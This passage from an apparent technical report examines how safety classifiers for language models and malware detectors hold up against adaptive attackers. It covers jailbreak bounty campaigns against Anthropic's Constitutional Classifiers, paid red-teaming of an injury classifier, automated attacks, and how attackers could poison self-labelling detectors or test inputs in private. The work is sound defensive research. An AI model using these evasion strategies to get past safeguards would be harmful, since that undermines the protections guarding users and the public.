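With a million rounds and d = 100, this gives a regret of about 26,000 for σ = 0.001, compared with 10,000 when inputs are independent. Letting attackers aim 1,000 times more precisely raises it only to about 37,000. The proof shows that the attacker's inputs can almost always be treated as part of a larger set of independent uniform draws, with roughly 1/σ draws for each input. If something is unlikely to go wrong in the larger set, it is also unlikely to go wrong for the attacker's inputs. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gave a result that also depended on a second measure of complexity, which can be infinite even when the VC dimension is small.

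These figures show how difficulty grows with the attacker's precision, but they are useless as forecasts for rare harm. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a million inputs contain 100 harmful ones, so a program that flags nothing makes only 100 mistakes. The theory also excludes attackers who reuse an input the classifier missed, because repeating an input puts all the probability on it.

### Attackers who choose freely

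An attacker who can choose inputs exactly is much more powerful, even against a classifier with a single threshold. Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly over a range, and those above an unknown cut-off are harmful. After n random examples, the cut-off must be between the highest harmless example and the lowest harmful one. That gap averages about 2/n of the range, so the error is on the order of 1/n. With 1,000 examples, the error is usually below 0.2%.

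Suppose an attacker picks the examples and always sends the middle of the interval where the cut-off could still be. Either answer is consistent with everything the learner has seen, so in the worst case the learner is wrong. Each round halves the interval and adds another mistake. With 1,024 points, an attacker can force 10 mistakes this way. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) credits Maass and Turán with proving that the exact maximum for n points is log₂ n, rounded down. By Daga and Ramu's own formula, the learner can make 18 mistakes on 1,024 points if the rule flags a middle range and so has two boundaries.

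The Littlestone dimension of a family of classifiers is the number of mistakes that an attacker can force on the best possible learner. It is infinite for classifiers defined by a cut-off on a continuous line, although their VC dimension is 1. In practice, a cut-off stored as a 32-bit number has about 4 billion possible values, so an attacker could force at most 32 mistakes.

Attackers with this much freedom can also make a random sample misleading. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, describe an attacker who sees which inputs end up in the sample. After each number that is sampled, the attacker sends only numbers larger than it, and after each number that is not, only smaller ones. The sample then consists of the smallest numbers sent. Woodruff and Zhou note that this would distort an estimate of the median.

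A builder who reviews random traffic to measure the FNR could face the same problem if reviews have visible consequences, such as bans. Keeping the choice of inputs secret prevents it, because attackers can't react to a sample they know nothing about. If they do know, a larger sample may still be enough. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, prove that a random sample of the order of

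(d + log 1/δ) / ε²

is large enough to estimate the share of inputs in every set in a family to within ε, with probability 1 − δ. The same formula holds for independent inputs, but with d as the VC dimension. Against an adaptive attacker, d is the Littlestone dimension. For thresholds on 1,024 points, an accuracy of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, the sample grows from about 1,600 to about 5,200, leaving out constants. If the Littlestone dimension is infinite, no fixed sample size is enough.

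Alon and colleagues also show that the best possible regret over T rounds is of the order of √(dT), where d is the Littlestone dimension. In some ways, these results overstate the danger from real attackers. The attacker in the theory can decide what the right answer was after the learner has answered, while a real attacker can't change whether a request is harmful. Real attackers also benefit only from misses. In the cut-off example, the builder could flag everything above the highest known harmless number and never miss, with an FPR of the order of 1/n. With thousands of features, though, the uncertain region can include so much ordinary traffic that flagging all of it is impractical.

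The theory is too optimistic in assuming that the learner finds out the right answer after every round. A classifier's builder usually doesn't hear about the harmful inputs it misses, so the classifier can make the same mistake indefinitely.

### When the assumption is still usable

A learning curve can still give a useful forecast if adaptive attackers send few of the harmful inputs. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of ordinary harmful inputs and 90% of those from adaptive attackers. If adaptive attackers send 1% of the harmful inputs, the overall FNR is 5.9%, close to the forecast. If they send 10%, it is 13.5%. None of the work above measures this share for any real service, so the builder has to estimate it. The estimate should count inputs rather than people, because attackers who find an input the classifier misses may send far more than anyone else.

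Goodfellow's 2018 lecture includes a similar calculation for image classifiers. A classifier that resisted small alterations made more mistakes on unaltered images than an undefended one, so it was the better choice only if attackers had altered at least about 7.1% of the images. He adds that this share may depend on which classifier is used, because weaker classifiers may attract more attackers.

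The i.i.d. forecast is also much more reliable when attackers commit to a method before the builder trains a classifier than when they can study the deployed classifier first. If attackers commit first, the builder can train on examples of their method, and Goodfellow says that the builder usually wins. Text CAPTCHAs are the distorted words that websites use to keep out automated programs. Their designers were the side trying to fool the classifier, and they moved first. Programs have been able to read text CAPTCHAs since 2013. People who copy old attack templates without checking whether they still work have also committed to a method, so the builder can treat their inputs as draws from a known distribution, at least until they switch templates.

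How easily attackers can study a classifier depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Goodfellow contrasts two cases. Someone who tries to fool a face-recognition system at a guarded entrance may be arrested after one failure, so a low error rate deters attackers. Someone who wants to get a fake image past a detector can upload many versions from anonymous accounts without risk and then spread whichever one passes, so even 99% accuracy on random images offers little protection.

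For cases in between, the builder can convert the FNR into a price. If each caught attempt costs the attacker an amount C, such as the price of a new account, the average cost of reaching the first miss is

C(1 − q)/q.

If each account costs $10, a made-up figure, finding one miss costs an attacker $190 on average at an FNR of 5% and about $10,000 at an FNR of 0.1%. An attacker who would gain less than that from a single success has no reason to try. But if the attacker can reuse the miss for 10,000 messages, the search costs only about $1 per message even at the lower FNR.

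Banning accounts also requires better precision than many rare-harm classifiers have. In the running example, 8.7% of flagged inputs are harmful, so banning everyone after one flag would mostly punish harmless users. If the builder waits for three flags, an attacker with a 5% chance of evading the classifier on each attempt has a 14% chance of getting at least one harmful input through before losing the account. A harmless user who sends 100 messages has about a 0.015% chance of being flagged three times if the flags are independent. They often won't be, since a chemistry student, for example, may ask many questions that look suspicious for the same reason.

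Limiting requests slows the search without punishing anyone. Goodfellow notes that legitimate users of many services need few requests, while an attacker needs about 1/q. At 10 requests a day and an FNR of 0.1%, an attacker with one account would take 100 days on average to find a miss, which gives the builder time to change the classifier. An attacker with 100 accounts would take one day on average.

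Bans and limits work only if attackers have to test their inputs on the live system. If they can buy or download the same classifier, they can search in private without being banned or limited, then start the real attack with an input they already know will work. Goodfellow warns that a similar model may be enough, because inputs that fool one model often fool another. The FNR is then a poor guide to an attacker's chance of success, and the builder needs to know how much effort it takes to find a miss when failed attempts have no penalty.

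## How classifiers hold up when attackers search for misses

The most direct way to measure how much effort it takes to find a classifier's misses is to pay people to look for them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, did this in 2022 with a classifier that missed almost nothing on ordinary test data.

### A classifier for injuries in fiction

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues had a language model write the next sentence of fan fiction excerpts. A classifier screened each sentence and rejected any in which a character seemed to be injured. They treated a missed injury as a stand-in for a catastrophe, and chose injuries because people can recognize them without special training.

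The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, of which 10% contained an injury. They then ran three rounds of adversarial training, in which people or programs attack a classifier and the builder trains on labelled examples from the attacks. Contractors wrote 1,492 snippets by hand, a language model produced 12,514 paraphrases, and contractors wrote another 4,904 snippets using a software tool. In each round, the researchers removed as many ordinary snippets as they added from the attacks, so all four classifiers learned from the same number of labels.

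| Training data | Misses among 2,447 injuries | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets only | 2 | 25.5% |
| Handwritten attacks added | 3 | 27.0% |
| Paraphrases added | 2 | 27.8% |
| Tool-assisted attacks added | 2 | 24.5% |

On this evidence, adversarial training made no difference, but contractors took about twice as long to fool the last classifier as the first. With the tool, the average time to find a miss rose from 13 minutes to 26. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, with a 95% interval for the increase of 1.5 to 3.5 times.

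The ordinary test was too small to detect an improvement of this size. Two misses in 2,447 give a Wilson interval from 0.02% to 0.3%, and halving the FNR would have changed the expected count from two misses to one. Searching for a miss also takes far less time than one would estimate from the FNR. At 0.08%, someone submitting random injurious snippets would need about 1,200 attempts on average to find a miss, so a contractor with 20 minutes would have had to write one snippet every second. The contractors could see the classifier's score as they worked, which most attackers can't.

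The task contributed to the measurement problem. Ziegler and colleagues could tolerate an FPR of about 25% because the language model could always offer another sentence, and judges rated the filtered stories almost as good as unfiltered ones. In the running example, the same FPR would mean 2.5 million false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that much of the reliability came from these strict thresholds, and that their best and worst classifiers differed by only one miss on the ordinary test. If false alarms had been a bigger problem, they would have needed higher thresholds for flagging, and there would have been more misses to compare.

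A contractor's 44 minutes is also a poor guide to what a more skilled attacker could do. The misses contractors found tended to be borderline, particularly against the later classifiers. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they tried different approaches and found more blatant misses, with direct injuries.

Saved attacks can't replace a new search, because testing a classifier only on its predecessors' failures can make it look much safer than it is. The tool accepted only successful attacks, so each classifier missed every attack aimed at it. The last classifier caught most of the attacks aimed at earlier ones, but contractors using the tool still found a new miss every 26 minutes.

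### Red-teaming the Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers faced attackers with more time and larger rewards. Sharma and colleagues trained the classifiers largely on synthetic examples. They wrote a list of rules, called a constitution, describing permitted and forbidden content, and had a language model write questions and answers for each category of content. They then translated, paraphrased and disguised the examples for variety, and added harmless text from other sources. Generating examples avoids searching millions of real inputs for harmful ones, but the training data is not a sample of live traffic.

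The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly all harmful questions in a field. The test used ten questions about weapons of mass destruction. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave, though nine showed it answering more than six at that standard.

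This prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat site, so it was far too strict to use. The researchers did not run the same test on the later version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. That version blocked only chemical-weapons content, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and cut the success rate of generated attacks from 86% to below 5%. Those attacks included methods absent from its training data, but nobody adjusted them in response to its decisions. The researchers also chose its thresholds using their attack dataset, so the result may be slightly optimistic.

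The classifiers' false alarms were much more common in chemistry than overall. They blocked 3.4% of users' harmless chemistry conversations, in addition to those the model itself refused. They also flagged 1.5% of one set of chemistry exam questions and 26% of a harder set.

Cunningham and colleagues used similar red-teaming to compare four designs. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The intervals in the table are calculated from their counts and assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently at a steady rate.

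| Design | Queries | Vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability (95% interval) | Relative compute cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 (31,000 to 100,000) | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 (31,000 to 930,000) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 (49,000 to 350,000) | 28 | 0.036% |
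| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 (36,000 to 7.8 million) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. Queries from the same person are also correlated, so the intervals are too narrow.

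For the last two designs, Anthropic also raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants sample questions with grading guides. The classifiers protected different language models too, though the researchers doubt this matters much. Better instructions and larger rewards would tend to make vulnerabilities easier to find, so the results may understate the newer designs' advantage.

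The refusal rates need a similar adjustment. Most of the drop from the 0.38 percentage points published in 2025 to 0.05% didn't come from the new design, since Anthropic's own implementation of the older design refused 0.073% of live traffic. The newest system refuses slightly more than the two before it.

Participants spent about 1,736 hours in total on the newest system and found only one vulnerability. The person who found it reported spending 30 hours. Averaging only the successful searches therefore gives 30 hours per vulnerability, which understates the search effort because it leaves out everyone who found nothing.

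Even a long campaign can miss jailbreaks that other attackers would find. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the third design in 569,000 queries, but experts outside the program found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

Some failures were not classification errors. In the 2025 campaign, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. People attacking the whole system can find such faults, which don't show up in an FNR measured on the classifier alone.

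A successful attack may also be less useful than it appears, because it can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested the model on difficult science questions using two attacks of the kind that had got past the older design. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. They see the difference as a warning that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

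### What more data and larger classifiers added

Sharma and colleagues also measured how robustness changed with scale. They trained classifiers of five sizes, and separately trained one size on different shares of the data, then compared recall at a fixed FPR. Larger classifiers and more training data both raised recall on attacks, and more varied disguises in the training data generally did too. Adding synthetic harmless examples written from a list of permitted topics improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because the classifier could then better separate harmful from harmless inputs at the same FPR.

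The probe in the 2026 system stopped improving much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on about a quarter of their data and found that more examples didn't help. It missed about 1.4% of the harmful answers in a test built from roughly 7,000 exchanges with red-teamers whose attempts were not in the training data. A classifier that uses much more compute had a similar result. A probe can only add up weighted activations, so it may have reached the lowest miss rate possible for such a simple method.

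Combining the two classifiers worked better than using either alone. Their scores agreed less than the scores of two ordinary classifiers, so one could often catch what the other missed. The researchers tuned the weights on the test data, which would normally inflate the result, but equal weights did almost as well. Once a learning curve has flattened, adding a second classifier of a different kind may therefore help more than adding labels.

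All these comparisons used attacks made beforehand, so they give learning curves for harder test data. Nobody measured how the effort needed to find a new miss changed as the training data grew.

### Whether scale favors attackers or defenders

A computer program can repeat a search against many classifiers far more easily than people can. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used automated attacks on classifiers built from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (about 0.5 to 14 billion). For one of the six classification tasks, recognizing spam emails, the researchers trained each model on 20,000 examples. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct classification.

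On ordinary emails, the Pythia classifiers were about equally accurate, with the smallest scoring at least 98% and the largest at least 99%. Larger models resisted attacks better on average, but not always. The spam classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than the one with 124 million. But on film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest.

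Adversarial training worked much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attackers' success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute overall because each round required much more.

The researchers then compared the two sides' costs on the spam task. For each Pythia model, they plotted the compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate against the compute spent on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the relationship was roughly a straight line, which corresponds to

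attack compute = k · (training compute)^s.

If s were 1, doubling the training compute would double the attacker's cost. But s was below 1 for every model size, so a defender who kept the same model had to increase training compute by a larger factor than the attacker's cost increased. With an s of 0.5, for example, doubling the attacker's cost would take four times as much training compute.

k rose with model size, which is encouraging for defenders. Howe and colleagues conclude that if the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it. But some of the rise in k may come from measuring effort in compute. An attack has to run the model on each variation it tries, so each try takes more compute against a larger model. Adversarial training also takes more compute for the same reason.

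Suppose a model ten times as large needs the same number of training examples, and attackers need the same number of tries to fool it. Attack compute and defense compute are then both ten times as high. Because the smaller model's line has a slope s below 1, the larger model's point lies above that line, and k rises by a factor of 10^(1−s), or about three when s is 0.5. The larger model appears better defended, although fooling it takes no more attempts. The ratio of attack compute to defense compute also stays the same, so this kind of growth would never give defenders the lead.

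The measured trend probably includes some real improvement. Before adversarial training, larger Pythia models took more attack steps to fool, and each step took more compute, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of steps. The researchers also report that larger models kept any initial advantage during adversarial training but didn't extend it, which is weak support for the idea that defenders will gain an advantage over attackers.

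Compute is also an incomplete measure of either side's costs. Someone attacking an online service doesn't pay directly to run its classifier, and may care more about the number of attempts or accounts needed. The comparison leaves out the defender's expense of running the classifier on all traffic. If the classifier reads 10 million inputs, making it ten times larger multiplies the cost of classifying each one by ten.

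The extrapolation depends most on attackers using the methods the defender trained against. Robustness carried over well to a weaker kind of attack. Larger models also did better when the attack changed a slightly different part of the email, but no size reliably resisted a bigger change of this kind. For a new attack, the slope was even less favorable to the defender. Since real attackers choose their methods after the defender finishes training, the forecast that defense will win is weaker evidence than the results at the sizes studied.

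### Where robustness levels off for images

Researchers have studied robustness further in image classifiers, where a program can generate attacks that nobody has to check by hand. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs, with an attacker who could change each pixel only slightly. The best classifiers are almost 100% accurate on unaltered images. The paper's best model, trained on 300 million synthetic images, was 74% accurate under attack.

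Researchers fitted the additive formula used for language models, with images in place of text. The error floor and the benefit of additional images both depended on how realistic the synthetic images were. Less realistic images left a higher floor, which matters to anyone who generates synthetic positives to train a classifier.

The fitted curves level off at an accuracy of about 90%. Reaching that level would take around 10^30 computing operations, roughly a billion times as many as the researchers used for their best model. The exact figure is unreliable because it relies on extending the curves so far, but it suggests that scale alone won't bring accuracy to 90% soon.

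Part of the apparent limit came from the scoring. The attack had changed some pictures so much that their original labels no longer fitted, so a classifier that correctly recognized such a picture's new appearance would be marked wrong. In a small test, people were also only about 90% accurate on the altered images.

Disguising a harmful text request may also make it harmless or useless. Sharma and colleagues gave a sample of their red-teaming prompts to a model with no safety training and no classifiers. Only about 16% produced a harmful answer, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to avoid being blocked. Builders should therefore check that an input is still harmful before counting it as a miss.

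*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 existing image classifiers against attacks that changed a picture's colors, overlaid patterns on it or distorted it in other ways. The classifiers had been trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much training data reduced the attacks' success rate by 3.2 percentage points.

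Models trained on more data also tend to be larger, though. When the researchers separated the two effects, the gain from ten times as much data shrank to 0.46 points, while the gain from ten times as many parameters was 12.5 points. At 0.46 points per tenfold increase, going from the smallest dataset to the largest, which is about 18,000 times bigger, would add only 2 points.

The regression can't fully separate the effect of data volume from the effects of model size, design, training method and data quality, which also varied among the 36 models, so these figures don't prove that data volume barely matters. Among models of the same design within one family, those trained on more data were almost always more robust. Careful selection seemed to matter more than volume. The most robust model was trained on 142 million selected images, and some models trained on about 155 times as many were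 almost as robust.

Zimmerli and colleagues fixed most of the distortions in advance and didn't adapt them to each classifier's mistakes. Their curve therefore describes how well the models handle unusual images, which is easier to measure than resistance to an attacker's search for misses. They also fine-tuned three models on images with overlaid patterns, and these models learned to handle patterns of other shapes and sizes, but not unfamiliar colors.

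### Measuring effort to first miss

Ordinary test results can stay the same while the effort needed to find a miss doubles, so a builder who expects attackers should measure both. One way is to plot a learning curve that shows the ordinary FNR and the effort needed to find the first miss at each training size. None of these studies did this, but together they suggest how to do it.

At each size, attackers search until they find a miss or run out of time. If they find misses at a roughly steady rate, the average effort to a first miss is

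total effort by all attackers / number of attackers who found a miss.

The total has to include the unsuccessful searches, or the result will be too low, as the 30-hour figure was. In the made-up example below, the FNR follows the earlier curve with a floor of 2%, and attackers spend 200 hours on each classifier. The last column shows what the effort would be if it were inversely proportional to the FNR.

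| Training positives | FNR | Attackers who found a miss | Hours per miss | Hours expected from the FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12% | 40 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,600 | 7% | 28 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| 6,400 | 4.5% | 25 | 8.0 | 13.3 |

Here, with 16 times as many positives, the FNR falls by a factor of 2.7, but attackers need only 1.6 times as much effort. If both trends continued as power laws, halving the FNR again would take about 7 times as many positives, and doubling the effort would take about 60 times as many. A builder who looked only at the FNR would greatly overestimate how much protection the next batch of labels would add.

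The classifiers being compared need the same false positive rate (FPR) and definition of a miss, and their attackers need the same rewards and information. Ziegler and colleagues assigned each contractor to a random classifier each day without revealing which one, so that differences in skill would even out. Their results also suggest drawing separate curves for labels from ordinary traffic and labels from attacks, because replacing ordinary examples with adversarial ones doubled the effort needed to find a miss, without adding any labels.

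The measure has the same weakness as the FNR, because its precision depends on the number of misses. With 25 misses, the standard error is about 20%. Finding that many takes 200 hours in the example, but would take more than 43,000 at one vulnerability per 1,736 hours. When nobody finds a miss, the rule of three still gives a lower limit of the total effort divided by three. By that rule, the 4,720 hours spent on the 2025 prototype suggest that similar attackers would need at least about 1,600 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, though the prototype also refused 44% of traffic.

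Automated attacks would make the measurements cheaper, and a builder could run them at every training size and use human attackers at only a few. Automated and human attacks can give different results, so the builder would need to check that classifiers that resist automated attacks longer also resist people longer. In both cases, the measured effort applies only to attackers with similar skills, tools and access, and only until one of them shares a working method.

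## Retraining as attacks change

When attackers share a working method, inputs the classifier misses make up more of the traffic, and a learning curve measured on older data no longer describes the classifier's performance on current traffic. The builder can label examples of the new method and retrain. Whether this keeps misses low depends on how fast attacks change compared with how fast the builder can notice and label them.

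### Testing on later months

To measure drift, the builder trains a classifier on the early part of the data and tests it on each later month. A high FNR in those months may be due to drift or to too few training labels. The builder can separate the two causes by training a second classifier on the same number of examples, drawn at random from the whole period, and testing it on the same later inputs, which neither classifier saw in training. If the first classifier misses 12% of the harm and the second misses 5%, about seven percentage points are due to drift.

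Malware researchers have used time-ordered tests for years. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that faulty test designs had inflated the published scores of Android malware detectors. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended that study to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. They set three rules for a realistic test. Every training example must be older than every test example, the test set must have a realistic share of malware, and the malware and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates. Without the last rule, a detector might simply learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by looking for functions that Android added later.

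Kan and colleagues compared a random split with a time-ordered one for two detectors that use the same features, a linear classifier called Drebin and a neural network called DeepDrebin. They scored both detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Detector | F1, random split | F1, trained on 2014 and tested on 2015–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.36 |

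Random splits give higher scores because malware comes in families of close variants. A random training set is likely to include at least one member of every family in the test set, while a deployed detector must also classify families that emerged after its training. The comparison probably overstates the effect of drift, though, because the random split also gave the detectors more apps to train on.

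The decline wasn't steady. Drebin's F1 averaged 0.75 in the first three months of testing and 0.31 at the start of the third year. It recovered to 0.55 late in the fourth year, then fell to 0.14 in the last three months. A builder who tested on only one later month could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on the month. Even two years of testing can mislead, because the neural network seemed to resist drift better in the original two-year study, but Kan and colleagues found the two detectors about equal over all four years.

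### How far malware detectors decay

Later studies covered longer periods and found larger declines. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015, and trained four detectors on the apps from 2013 and 2014. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

| Test period | FNR | FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
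| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.996 |
| 2016–2017 | 51% | 1.9% | 0.74 |
| 2018–2025 | 64% | 1.3% | 0.78 |

False alarms halved while misses rose almost fortyfold. A company that reviewed only the apps its detector flagged might have concluded that the detector was improving. Lowering the threshold would have recovered some of the missed malware, but the drop in AUROC shows that the detector also became much worse at ranking malware above harmless apps.

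Better features might slow this decline. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, tested detectors on 858,859 apps using each app's code and permissions, its behavior when run in a controlled environment, and the way its functions call one another. With code and permissions alone, F1 fell from about 90% on apps from the training period to about 40% on somewhat later apps and about 30% on much later ones. Combining the kinds of information raised the best result on the much later apps from 36% to 48%, still far below 90%. The 48% figure may be slightly too high, because it comes from choosing the best combination for each detector and test period.

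Retraining helps more. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) tested detectors on apps from 2012 to 2018. A detector trained on the first year's data fell from an F1 of 0.99 to 0.76 within six months, and its false negative rate averaged 38% over the whole period. Retraining every month with 200 newly labelled apps lowered that average to 14% with the best earlier method, and to 9% with their own method, which also raised fewer false alarms.

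Their method learns to place apps from the same malware family very close together, other malware fairly close, and harmless apps far away. A new family is then more likely to land near known malware than among harmless apps. Each month, the method selects apps to be labelled, choosing those whose predicted labels fit poorly with the labels of their nearest neighbours. It also continues training the existing network instead of starting again. The newly labelled apps can be less than 1% of the training set, but the existing network makes its largest errors on them, so they influence further training the most.

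*CITADEL* (2025) calls the earlier retraining methods ineffective on long-term data. Its method also learns from unlabelled apps. On LAMDA, it reports an F1 more than 14 percentage points higher than earlier work, with 40% of the samples labelled.

### A jailbreak detector that labels its own data

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports a time-ordered test on jailbreaks. Its data covers ten months of 2023 and contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. The harmless requests come from WildChat, and about 900 of the jailbreaks come from a collection of forum posts, which the researchers relabelled, mostly by hand, because the original labels were too inaccurate.

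The other 3,000 are simulated uses of 76 templates from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers recovered the vote counts from archived copies of the site and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Half the time, on average, they chose templates in proportion to their total votes, to imitate novices who use well-known jailbreaks. Otherwise they chose in proportion to how fast the votes were rising, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest methods. They put a different harmful request into each template so that the detector couldn't succeed by memorizing requests.

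The researchers built the detector by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter language model on human labels from the first month. When they left it unchanged, its FNR rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They also tried retraining it every week, either with the correct label for every input or with self-labelling. In self-labelling, the current detector labels the past week's inputs, and the next detector trains on those labels as if they were correct. The table shows average FNRs over the test period.

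| Retraining | FNR at an FPR of 1% | FNR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Weekly, correct labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weekly, the detector's own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Self-labelling thus did as well as having people label every input, and it needed no human labels after the first month. Piet and colleagues attribute this to slow drift. If a new template resembles the old ones, the detector already flags nearly every use of it, so the detector's labels are about as good as a person's. Training on those labels makes the detector more confident about the new template and better able to detect the next variation.

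### Where self-labelling fails

The same process can make the next detector worse. When the current detector misses a new attack, it labels the attack harmless, and the next detector learns that label. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier malware detector, DroidEvolver, that labelled its own training data and quickly poisoned itself with wrong labels.

Piet and colleagues found that self-labelling also needs enough human labels to start with. When they repeated the experiment with only one week of human labels, the self-labelling detector couldn't reach an FPR of 0.1%, so the next table compares FNRs at an FPR of 0.3%.

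| Retraining | FNR, own labels | FNR, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Monthly | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Weekly | 2.7% | 0.2% |

At an FPR of 1%, weekly self-labelling had an FNR of 2.5%, slightly worse than the 2.0% for never retraining. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so small differences may be chance. But the gap between the detector's labels and correct ones is large in every row where the detector was retrained, which suggests that the labels were the problem.

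They also tried to save computation by retraining on only the half of the data the detector was least certain about. With the full first month of human labels, this raised the FNR from 0.2% to 2.2% at an FPR of 1%. Active learning often selects the least certain inputs for people to label, but a detector that labels its own data is most likely to mislabel those inputs.

The self-labelling detector failed most clearly on unfamiliar attacks. It missed 0.3% of familiar attacks. Piet and colleagues also tested it on two families of jailbreaks generated by search programs, neither of which appeared in the ten months of data. It caught 10% of the successful attacks from one family and 14% from the other. The 2,800 test prompts contain only 56 distinct attack strings, so the design effect makes these figures much less precise than the number of prompts suggests, but the detector still missed most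 of the attacks.

The 76 templates limit the main result in the same way. A 28-day window contains 280 simulated attacks and perhaps 90 from forums, so an FNR of 5.5% is about 20 misses, which could all come from one or two templates. The pace of drift also depends partly on the researchers' model of how people choose jailbreaks. For example, they treated each template as first appearing on the day its votes peaked. Real users may have switched methods faster or slower.

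Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector, or at least don't design jailbreaks to get past it. An attacker who knew about it could choose a method unlike the familiar ones, and self-labelling would then train the detector to treat that method as harmless.

Retraining a detector on its own labels is also harder when harmful inputs are rare. About one input in six in this dataset is a jailbreak, so at an FPR of 0.1%, more than 99% of the inputs that the detector labels harmful are harmful. At the same FPR and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about 9% would be, and the next detector would train on ten false positives for each true positive. A builder could use a much stricter threshold for labelling than for blocking, but would then collect only the most obvious attacks, which are the least useful for training. Reviewing the flagged inputs by hand would remove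 the false positives but would not find attacks that the detector missed.

### Learning from one observed attack

A builder may not need many examples of a new attack to defend against it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well defenses for three language models could adapt after seeing one or a few successful examples of each of six jailbreak strategies. For each strategy, a language model wrote up to 1,000 variants that imitated the style of the observed attacks but made different harmful requests. The defenses learned from both the variants and the originals.

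The best of five defenses was an input classifier that the researchers fine-tuned on the variants and on harmless chats. After one example of each strategy, the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by 99.6%, and that of altered versions, which the defense hadn't seen, fell by 93.6%. The researchers adjusted the classifier's threshold to avoid extra refusals, and refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. A defense that wrote text-matching rules did nearly as well on the original strategies but much worse on the altered ones.

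When the classifier trained only on repeated copies of the one observed example, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over original and altered strategies. With 1,000 generated variants per strategy, the success rate fell to about 1.3%. It was also about 40% lower when the strongest model wrote the variants than when the weakest did, although it didn't fall steadily as the models became more capable.

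This seems to conflict with the spam experiments of Tyagi and Heimersheim, in which generating ten or twenty times as many positives made probes worse. One possible reason is that language models helped write some of the test jailbreaks, so the generated variants may have resembled the test attacks more than generated spam resembles real spam. Peng and colleagues mention that similarity between the attacking and generating models may have affected their results. The variants might help less against attacks that people write.

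Peng and colleagues also chose the altered strategies in advance, so these weren't a response to the new defense. They acknowledge that attackers who learn how a defense adapts may find ways to exploit it. Their benchmark therefore measures how fast a builder can block a known attack and its close variants, but not how attackers would respond.

### A budget for labels that expire

If attacks keep changing, old labels lose their value, and a builder can't reach every target on a learning curve by collecting labels for longer. Suppose, for illustration, that a label is useful for 10 weeks and worthless afterwards, and that 200 newly labelled positives arrive every week. After 10 weeks, about 2,000 positives count towards n, and the number stays there because old labels expire as fast as new ones arrive. With a made-up learning curve of

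FNR(n) = 2n^(−0.5),

the FNR settles near 4.5%. The table compares this with an ordinary forecast, in which labels never expire.

| Weeks of labelling | 200 a week, never expire | 200 a week, expire after 10 weeks | 800 a week, expire after 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
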